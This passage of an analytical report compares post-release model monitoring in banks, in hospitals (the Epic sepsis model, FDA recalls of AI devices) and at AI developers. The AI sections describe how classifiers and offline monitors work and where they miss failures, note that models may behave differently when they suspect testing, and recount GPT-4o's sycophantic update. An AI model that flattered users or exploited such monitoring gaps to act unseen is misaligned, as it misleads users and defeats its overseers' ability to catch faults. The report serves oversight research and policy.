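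Some of that caution was reasonable. A mistaken downgrade of a $200 billion bank can block mergers and do wider harm, whereas a mistaken loan rating reduces one borrower's credit. Still, supervisors could make a downgrade the default response to the clearest warning signs. If a bank breached its own interest rate limit for, say, three quarters in a row, its rating would fall automatically unless supervisors explained in writing why it should stay the same. SVB would have met that test well before 2022 if its breaches had lasted that long without a break. A change in the bank's model would not count as fixing a breach until examiners had checked it.

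## Monitoring of prediction models in banks and hospitals

Silicon Valley Bank's model predicted that the bank's income would rise when it was about to fall. Since 2011, US regulators had been asking banks to check such models before and after putting them to use. Prediction models are easier to judge than bonds or whole banks, because people can count how often they are right. If a credit model gives 1,000 borrowers each a 3 per cent chance of default within a year, about 30 should default, and a year later the bank can see how many did. A hospital can do the same with a model that predicts illness.

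### Who checks a bank's models

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7, described several roles. Developers build and test a model. Validators check its design, data and accuracy before the bank uses it. In general, validators should not be responsible for developing or using the model, or have a stake in whether it passes. If they find significant faults, the bank should hold the model back or allow it only under tight limits. The model's owner, usually in the business unit that relies on it, is accountable for its use and performance. Internal audit checks that the others are doing their jobs.

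The regulators treated monitoring as a continuing part of validation and did not assign it to any one of these groups. They accepted that developers and users might be best placed to do some of the work, provided an independent party reviewed it critically. A bank could therefore let the owner run the monthly checks and have validators review the results. The regulators also wanted banks to review every model at least once a year.

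A bank that works this way reverses the rating agencies' arrangement. At S&P, the analysts who dealt with the issuer made the first judgement, and a surveillance group then watched the bond. At the bank, independent validators make the first judgement, and the model's owner, who depends on the model, watches it afterwards. The owner counts as a separate monitor by the definition used here, because the owner took no part in the validators' approval and does not report to them. But an owner whose business depends on the model has a good deal to lose by finding fault with it.

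The regulators warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that works in their favour, and may assume that a model is sound because its results look good for the bank. A lending unit will complain quickly about a model that overestimates defaults, because the unit loses business. It has little reason to question a model that underestimates them, since it can then lend more and report higher profits for a while.

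Independent validators who check a model before it is used can prevent the harm a bad one would do, but they have less evidence because the model has not yet made a real decision. The 2011 guidance gave risk-control staff the authority to restrict models already in use, which is more power than the FDA's drug safety office had.

### The guidance in force since April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Validation still generally comes before first use, monitoring follows, and the bank should make clear who is responsible for each. But a bank with an urgent business need may start using a model before validation is complete if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The regulators no longer suggest a yearly review and instead let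 the timing vary with the model.

They also put less weight on organisational separation. Reviewers need "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank arranges its departments. This changes the emphasis more than the principle, since the regulators had already written in 2011 that independence was "not an end in itself". The change is sensible enough, but an examiner needs much longer to judge whether a review was rigorous than to check a reporting line.

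The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents.

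The guidance describes good practice but gives no figures on how many faulty models validators miss or who catches them later. Hospitals provide better data on this.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100.

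The usual measure of such a model is its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUC of about 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a chapter of an online guide to AI in academic medical centres.

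Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). By then, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it. The researchers described their study as the first independent validation of the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

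Epic disputed the study. Part of the gap in results came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model could score well by flagging cases they already suspected.

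The study was published in June 2021, about three years after the model's release. The Michigan records ran from December 2018 to October 2019, so the evidence had existed for 20 months before other hospitals could read about it. Sepsis typically appears within hours or days of a patient's arrival, so any large hospital could have run the same test within about a year of the release.

Epic released a revised version in November 2022, trained on each hospital's own records and on a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's figures showing that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original and 95 were using the new one. Unlike S&P, which had kept its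 better model for new bonds, Epic offered its better model to existing customers, but many had not taken it up four years after the Michigan study. Some may have lacked the staff to train and test it. The Michigan researchers could publish their findings but had no power over other hospitals.

The revised model performs better than the original. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. The original model, running unseen in the background, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. But when the researchers set the revised model to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, roughly three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The study was the first large test of the revised model at several health systems, and it came more than three years after the model's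 release.

### Alerts that change the outcome

A good model can score poorly if doctors act on its alerts and prevent the illness it predicted, because the alerts then look wrong.

Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless staff intervene. A model flags 100 patients, including 60 of those who would deteriorate. The table shows what the hospital would see later, depending on how well staff treat the flagged patients.

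| | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Other patients who deteriorate | Alerts that look right | Deteriorations the model seems to have caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the alerts | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Treatment saves two in three | 20 | 40 | 20% | 33% |
| Treatment saves nine in ten | 6 | 40 | 6% | 13% |

The model is equally good in every row, but it looks worse as it helps to save more patients. The hospital would see the same figures as in the middle row if only 60 patients were going to deteriorate, a much weaker model flagged 20 of them among its 100 alerts, and everyone ignored the alerts. A monitoring team that sees only alerts and outcomes therefore cannot tell these two models apart.

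*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. If the drugs work, the patients stay healthy and the predictions look mistaken.

A harmful model can also look accurate. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die regardless of treatment, so doctors stop treating them. The patients then die, and the predictions appear correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm patients in this way and still have a good AUC. The paper also suggests that a poor result like the one from Michigan could arise partly because the model was helping patients.

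That is possible in principle, but it is probably not the main explanation for the sepsis model. After the four health systems stopped showing staff the original model's alerts but kept it running, it still did worse than the new version at every site. The comparison is imperfect because staff were by then acting on the new version's alerts.

Those alerts may even have made the new version look better than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing. An alert that prompted a doctor to place those orders could therefore make it more likely that the alert was counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch.

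Hospitals can measure a model's true accuracy by withholding its alerts for a random selection of patients, but this may put those patients at risk once staff rely on the model. A safer choice is a silent trial before launch, in which the model makes predictions that staff don't see. The trial can reveal that a model is poor from the start, but not that it gets worse after launch.

Banks have a similar problem. A lender that turns away everyone with a bad credit score never learns which of them would have repaid.

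### Outcomes that arrive late

Suppose that on 1 January a bank starts using a model that predicts whether a borrower will default within 12 months. The bank cannot fully check the loans it makes in January until the end of the following January. If it needs six months of loans for a reliable count, it has to wait until the end of June of the following year, when it will have been using the model to make loans for 18 months.

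The 2011 guidance recommended supplementing the full comparison with "early warning" measures that start soon after a model's launch. In this example, the bank could count borrowers who miss one of their first three payments. That would expose a model that badly underestimates risk, but the bank would learn little about borrowers who fall behind in month ten.

Hospitals face the same wait for outcomes. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of a model that predicts death within six months. Checking can also be slow because someone has to read each patient's record to find out what happened. Neither problem explains why it took three years to expose the sepsis model's failures, since the Michigan team used records the hospital already had.

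### Poor from the start or worse over time

Models do also deteriorate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one, because patients, treatments and record-keeping all change. *Evaluation and Monitoring* describes three ways this drift can happen:

- The patients change, for instance because the local population ages.
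- The link between the data and the illness changes, as happened to many hospital models during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- Someone alters the record system, and the model starts receiving data in a form that it was not built for.

The Epic model's failure at Michigan was mostly one that the original assessors missed. The test began in the year the model was released, which left little time for drift, and the use of billing codes and antibiotic orders was a design choice. The evidence from other hospitals is less clear. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the original model have given AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more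 cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A model can therefore work tolerably in one hospital and be faulty from the first day in another. In the second hospital, the failure is partly the decision to install the model without a local test.

A hospital needs to know how a model performed at the beginning to tell whether it has drifted or was always poor. The figures below are invented and describe a model whose developer reports an AUC of 0.80.

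| | First three months | Two years later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.64 | 0.63 | Poor from the start |
| Hospital B | 0.79 | 0.66 | Drift |
| Hospital C | Not measured | 0.65 | Unknown |

Software that looks only for changes would flag the model at Hospital B but not the one at Hospital A. To find the problem at Hospital A, someone has to compare the model's accuracy with the developer's figure, or with the lowest accuracy that would make the model worth using. Hospital C could still find out what went wrong by running the model on its stored records from the first three months.

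Hospital B may be able to retrain its model on recent patients, but Hospital A should probably examine why it bought its model and whether it chose its others the same way.

### How many hospitals check their models

In 2024, 71 per cent of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records, according to a national survey that about half of hospitals answered (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 2025). The table shows how many of the hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated it.

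| | All or most models | Some or a few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after adoption | 58% | 20% | 18% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the questions concerned evaluation on the hospital's own data, the kind of test that exposed the sepsis model's failings. Hospitals are also checking their models more thoroughly. In 2023, only 63 per cent had tested all or most of them for accuracy.

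Very few hospitals reported doing no monitoring. A larger share, 18 per cent, didn't know, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. The hospitals were also reporting on themselves, and "evaluation" could mean anything from a study like Michigan's to a quick look at a vendor's dashboard. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report testing for accuracy and bias, although they may need it most, since their patients may differ most from those the developer studied.

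Three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one group as responsible for evaluation, and a quarter named four. Two-thirds named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60 per cent named heads of departments, and 41 per cent named IT staff. Chang and colleagues compare this arrangement to the three lines of defence in banking. The resemblance is loose, because the three lines have different jobs and the third is independent of the other two. A hospital's committee may include the department head who asked for the model. When four groups are accountable, each may also assume that another is doing the checking.

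Hospitals are also adding tools that are harder to check. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77 per cent of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier. Hospitals most often use it to write up consultation notes, which give monitors no single later outcome to compare with a prediction.

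### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI that counts as a medical device, such as software that reads scans, needs authorisation from the FDA. Most such devices go through a route called 510(k), which does not require the manufacturer to test the device on patients in advance. If a fault appears later, the manufacturer may have to recall the device, which can mean correcting it instead of removing it.

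*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. About 3.4 per cent of the devices had a recall in their first year, compared with an average of about 1.2 per cent in each of the next four years. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

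Such early recalls suggest that the original assessors missed failures, as do bank loans that went bad within six months. But some of these recalls concerned physical hazards or changes the manufacturer made after clearance, and users may watch new devices more closely.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices authorised by August 2024 had been recalled. The typical recall came 458 days after authorisation, and a quarter took about three years or longer. The true delay is probably longer, because many devices were still new when the study ended and faults that take longer to appear had not yet been found.

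Both research teams examined whether better testing beforehand would have helped. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8 per cent of devices that had no clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those that had one. However, they also recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1 per cent of those that are software alone. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, the link between missing clinical evidence and recalls was much weaker and could have been due to chance. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their figure may be too high.

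Ren and colleagues also searched for earlier signs of trouble in the FDA's database of reported problems and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Their search by name may have missed some reports, and manufacturers may also have found many of these faults through their own checks. Where there were reports, the most common problem was that people had used the recalled devices in ways the manufacturer did not expect, which a laboratory test before release is unlikely to find.

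When Lee and colleagues collected their data in November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

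## What monitoring teams at AI developers can see

The developer of a chatbot rarely learns whether a reply was right or did harm, whereas a hospital that uses a sepsis model can find out within days which patients had sepsis. People ask chatbots about almost anything, and most conversations end without anyone recording the outcome. The developer's monitoring team therefore has to find the failures, among far more conversations than people could read, before it can count them.

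### Who tests and who watches

Several groups examine Anthropic's Claude models before release. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* mentions policy tests by its Safeguards team, research on future risks by its Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science team, and evaluations by outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The Safeguards team also monitors the model after release. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team writes the rules for customers, advises on training, tests new models, enforces the rules after release and investigates misuse. Anthropic has advertised for a Safeguards analyst to help ensure that models meet its standards "before and after launch". Different people may do most of the testing and most of the monitoring, but they belong to the same team, so this is not a separate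 monitoring team by the definition used here.

Combining assessment and monitoring has some of the advantages that critics of separation would expect. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. The company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts before the launch. A team that received the product only after release would have had to discover the problem for itself. The drawback is that people who helped clear a model may be slower to see what they overlooked.

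Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a report on the most serious risks every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

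At Anthropic, the same officer approves decisions to release models and oversees how the company carries out the policy. Evidence that a released model is riskier than expected can go to the person who approved its release, much as S&P's surveillance group answered to the executive in charge of new ratings. Anthropic has some protections. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to an executive who does not work under the officer, and the board gets a quarterly update on such reports. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

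Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

The Safeguards team can act on what it finds in two ways. It can change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives with every conversation, or it can work with the training teams on the reward models that score a model's answers during training. Changing the system prompt is quick but shallow. Working on the reward models may correct the underlying behaviour, but users benefit only when a newly trained model reaches them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) similarly says that developers usually have to correct deployed models in general too quickly to retrain them fully.

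OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published policies on who decides how to handle severe risks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders. The leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees them. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, plans for dealing with a dangerous capability go to internal councils for approval. Both companies, like Anthropic, make the final judgement on severe risks internally.

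*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored zero for having an executive dedicated to risk, while Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Most also scored close to zero for committing to look for risks that nobody has yet identified, the commitment that matters most for catching what the original assessors missed. The scores cover only what companies promise on paper. A company may have auditors its policy doesn't mention, or may fail to keep its promises.

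### How they look for failures

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a program that sorts text or images into categories such as "harmless" and "possible fraud". Anthropic uses Claude models as classifiers, each checking for a particular kind of violation during the conversation. If a classifier flags a conversation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a few cases, stop it from answering. Staff can also warn the user or close the account.

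A classifier must use little compute per token, because it processes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), and it must rarely interrupt harmless conversations. It is also built to detect only the kinds of harm its designers thought of. When one Claude model checks another, both may make the same errors, just as a surveillance analyst who reuses the original analyst's model may repeat that model's mistakes. But the classifier has a much narrower task and doesn't have to produce answers that users like, so the overlap may be small. Developers could measure the overlap by planting known failures in test conversations and counting those that both the testers and the classifier miss.

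Reports of child abuse images give some idea of how searching for known material differs from recognising new material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports after matching uploaded images to a database of known ones. It made another 2,018 using a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images, and 193 about other offences such as grooming. About 85 per cent of the reports relied on images that somebody else had already found. The figures cover what users uploaded, not mistakes by Claude, and don't show how many new images the classifier missed.

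Monitors can also examine finished conversations. Because nobody is waiting for an answer, they can use slower and more thorough methods than a live classifier, and people can read a sample. Anthropic listed this "offline monitoring" in its May 2025 plan for its most dangerous models, along with live classifiers and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses.

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. A request for a friendly comment about a politician is innocent, but 400 such requests from one account, each in a different person's voice, look like a propaganda campaign. To find such patterns, Anthropic uses a model to summarise each interaction and then analyses all of an account's summaries together.

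Aggregate usage analysis works at an even larger scale. Anthropic's Clio tool groups conversations by topic, so that staff can see what people use Claude for without reading individual exchanges. This can reveal uses that nobody planned for, but it is poor at finding rare faults, since ten bad answers among ten million conversations are unlikely to form their own topic. Rao and colleagues also note that Clio cannot establish for certain what a user intended.

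User reports are a developer's version of the fire alarms that Congress relies on, and they can reveal problems no designer anticipated. But participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys. A user who receives a confident but false answer may be happy with it and so may not report it.

Account investigations start from a suspicion. Anthropic's investigators look for unusual bursts of activity, compare accounts with outside reports of attacks, and follow forums where criminals discuss their methods. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. The company says it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards. Investigators who find a criminal using Claude may well discover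 a gap that the original assessors missed, but they are unlikely to discover that Claude gives poor medical advice to honest people.

Most of these methods are better at catching users who misuse a model than at catching the model's bad answers. Anthropic monitors its models' own conduct more directly when its employees use them. Its February 2026 risk report lists automatic checks on how staff use its coding agent and on the changes they propose to the company's code. By the end of August, the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

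### A failure that occurs once in a million conversations

Monitoring can catch failures that the original assessors missed, but it may do so slowly. For example, if a new model gave dangerous advice in one of every million conversations, and users had 10 million conversations with it a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day.

Before release, the original assessors test the model in 10,000 realistic conversations. Their chance of meeting the failure at least once is

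1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance they would need about 3 million conversations, which users will produce in the first seven hours or so after release.

The 1 per cent figure somewhat understates what assessors can find, because it applies to failures that nobody thought to look for. Assessors usually try to provoke failures. If they guess the right subject and make a failure a thousand times as likely, 10,000 tests will produce about ten examples. However, models now often suspect that they are being tested and may behave differently with real users, which weakens evidence from before release.

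Suppose 10 failures a day occur after release. The monitoring team runs a classifier on a random 1 per cent of conversations, and the classifier detects half of the failures in that sample. The team then catches an average of 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05 failures a day, or one every 20 days. About 200 failures occur in that time.

The classifier may also flag harmless conversations. If it does so 0.1 per cent of the time, the daily sample of 100,000 conversations produces about 100 false alarms. Over 20 days, someone has to review about 2,000 false alarms to find one real failure, and has to recognise it. If the team treats a single case as a fluke and waits for three, the average delay grows to 60 days, during which 600 failures occur.

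Checking more conversations shortens the delay but creates more work:

| Share of conversations checked | Real failures caught | Failures that occur for each one caught | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One every 20 days | 200 | 100 |
| 10% | One every 2 days | 20 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 5 a day | 2 | 10,000 |

Every row has 2,000 false alarms for each real failure. If a person needs three minutes to dismiss a false alarm, the smallest sample takes five hours a day to review and the largest takes 500 hours, which would require more than 60 full-time reviewers working every day of the week.

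A second, more careful classifier can screen the flagged conversations before staff review them. Suppose it checks only the conversations that the first one flags, removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 90 per cent of the real failures. The developer can then check every conversation and pass about 100 false alarms and 4.5 real failures a day to its staff. The reviewers have about the same workload as with the 1 per cent sample and see 90 times as many failures. The developer has to pay for the extra computing, and the second classifier has to be good at identifying the cases that the first misclassified.

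Even with the 1 per cent sample, the team catches only one failure in 200 but has about a 78 per cent chance of catching at least one within 30 days. If the developer's testers had missed many different faults, each as frequent and as recognisable as this one, the team would find about 78 per cent of them in a month. That is a respectable conditional catch rate, but by then about 300 people would have received dangerous advice because of each fault.

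The weakest assumption is that the classifier recognises half the cases. Its designers can train it to do that only if they have some idea what the failure looks like, in which case the testers could probably have looked for it too. If nobody expected the failure, the classifier might recognise only 1 per cent of cases. The average wait with the small sample would then be 1,000 days, longer than many models stay in use.

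Users may do better in that case. The small sample catches 0.5 per cent of failures when the classifier works as assumed, so users will usually find the fault first if more than one affected user in 200 complains and somebody reads the complaints. Users lose this advantage if the advice looks sensible to them, because they then have little reason to complain.

### Privacy and the memory of the monitoring team

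People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and companies promise to protect what they say, so a developer may not be free to read every conversation, as it is in the example. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A topic summary protects users better than a transcript, but an analyst may need the transcript to tell whether an answer was wrong. Even records without names can identify someone through the times and details of their activity.

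Legal limits also stop organisations from sharing findings with each other. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may forbid sharing the logs at all. An outside researcher who suspects a fault in a model may therefore be unable to check it against the developer's records, and the developer may not know that the researcher suspects one.

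A company can look back only as far as it keeps conversations. In April 2026 Anthropic completed an internal study of how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by August it was moving towards 30-day data retention for its most capable models so that it could detect misuse spread over several requests.

Retention also lets the team retest old conversations when it learns of a new failure. If the developer in the example kept everything for 30 days, it would have 300 million conversations on file when somebody discovered the dangerous advice, including about 300 cases of it. The team could search them immediately with a new classifier, see what the cases had in common, and perhaps warn the people affected. If the developer had kept nothing, it would have to wait for new cases at ten a day. Keeping the records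 also creates a privacy risk, because someone could steal 300 million private conversations.

### Conversations that never reach the team

A classifier can catch problems only in the content it is run on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that for eleven months Anthropic did not run its biological weapons classifiers on conversations with its own contractors. That gap was within one company, but others arise because no single organisation runs the whole product.

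Many people use a model through another company's app. A bank might buy access to a model, add its own instructions and customer records, and offer the result as an assistant. The model's developer may see the inputs and outputs, but it doesn't know what the bank's staff do with the answers. The bank knows how its staff use them but can't look inside the model. Participants in Rao and colleagues' study complained that they could not see how outside applications used their data, and that employees used AI tools through personal accounts their employers could not monitor.

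This division matters because each side often has evidence the other lacks. When Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline could have checked the answer against its actual policy. A developer monitoring the same conversation would have had nothing to compare the answer with, so the conversation would have looked normal.

Vadlamani and colleagues describe three usual levels of access to a model. A developer's staff can examine the model's inner workings and training data. Regulators and trusted auditors get partial access, or occasionally more. Outside researchers and users see only inputs and outputs, but they may observe behaviour that never appeared in controlled tests. Making the developer's monitors more independent would not let them see what users see.

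Agents are harder to monitor than chatbots. An agent might search a customer's files, write a program, run it on a rented server and email the result to a supplier. Each system keeps its own log, if it keeps one, and someone has to combine the logs to reconstruct what happened. Participants in the workshops said that monitoring long agent tasks was particularly expensive. Researchers have proposed giving each agent an identifier that other systems could record, but there is no common standard yet, and the records could expose the agent's user.

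Developers cannot see how other people use copies of a model after releasing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can run a copy on their own computers, and the developer receives no conversations, alarms or usage statistics from it. One of Rao and colleagues' participants called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, much as Epic could not make hospitals replace its first sepsis model.

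The developer of an open model can still find some of the faults in the copies that other people run. If it also offers the model through its own service, a fault that shows up there will probably exist in the copies too. It can retest the model whenever somebody invents a better test. Outside researchers can study an open model much more closely than a closed one, so they may find faults that the developer's staff missed. But people often train their copies further for their own purposes. Any fault that this training introduces is a later failure, and examining the original model will not reveal it.

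### Failures that set off no alarm

Some failures pass every automatic check. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) covers 36 public incidents, drawn from sources such as court papers, regulatory filings and companies' own accounts. In 53 per cent of them, people discovered the failure only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later.

This is a small sample, and one researcher assembled it. It includes only failures that somebody found and made public, so it can't show how common silent failures are. Leaving out undiscovered failures would make the 53 per cent figure too low, but failures that an alarm catches within minutes seldom end up in court, which would make it too high.

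Bajaj's distinction between two causes of silence is more useful than the percentage. Sometimes the evidence was available but nobody had set up a check, as when a company could have scanned a chatbot's answers for personal data but didn't. The remedy is to add the check. In other cases, the team can't distinguish the failure from normal operation using the data it currently receives. A separate team with the same data would miss the failure too, so the remedy is a new source of evidence, such as experts who judge a sample of answers.

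Harm is especially difficult to detect when it is spread thinly across many users. If a model flattered its users slightly too much, thousands of people could become a little more confident in bad decisions, yet no single conversation would look like an incident and no individual could show that the model had harmed them. Rao and colleagues raise this as a general problem with incident reports. A developer might detect the flattery by comparing how two versions of a model answer the same questions, but it would need to follow users for months to find out whether the flattery harmed them.

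Rao and colleagues' participants stressed the need for a baseline of normal behavior to compare a deployed model with, and for thresholds that would trigger a review. Without a baseline, a developer has nothing to compare later measurements with, like the hospital that did not measure its model in the first three months.

### What the law requires

Governments have begun turning some of the companies' voluntary policies into legal duties. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act.

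The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which also commits them to monitoring their models after release and giving the office their safety framework. SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers their internal use of models. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

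The table gives the deadlines for a first report under the code as the EU published it in July 2025 and under the two state laws as enacted.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
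| California SB-53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |

These deadlines all start when the developer learns of the incident. They limit how long a company can withhold bad news, which was a large part of the delay at S&P, but not how long it can take to notice a fault. In the one-in-a-million failure example, the developer could miss about 200 cases over 20 days without filing any report late. A developer can also report a fault on time without correcting it.

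The definitions leave out many of the failures that monitoring teams look for. California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, including cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It would not normally cover a model that gives thousands of people wrong tax advice.

A duty to report incidents can also discourage companies from looking for them. A company that checks every conversation will find more reportable incidents than a rival that checks 1 per cent, and may look more dangerous. The EU code reduces this problem by requiring monitoring as well as reports. Regulators could also ask each company how much of its traffic it checks and how many planted failures its monitors catch, so that a low number of incidents would count in its favour only if it had looked properly.

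## Who found the failures of released AI models

AI developers have published accounts of several failures from 2025 and 2026, and outside researchers have uncovered others. Some were faults in a model's own behaviour, and others were misuse, in which people got a working model to help them do harm. The cases can be compared by whether the fault existed at release, whether any assessor had noticed it, who first saw it after release, how long the developer took to act, and what changes the developer made.

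### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how this behaviour had reached users.

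The update had done well on most of OpenAI's standard tests. A small number of users had tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, and OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and released the update.

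This still counts as a missed failure, because nobody had identified the flattery. But the original assessors had sensed that something was wrong, so OpenAI could have avoided the problem without a second team by taking them more seriously.

The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating to judge the result. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, training will produce more of them, and those answers will then score well in the test. OpenAI thinks the new signal weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check.

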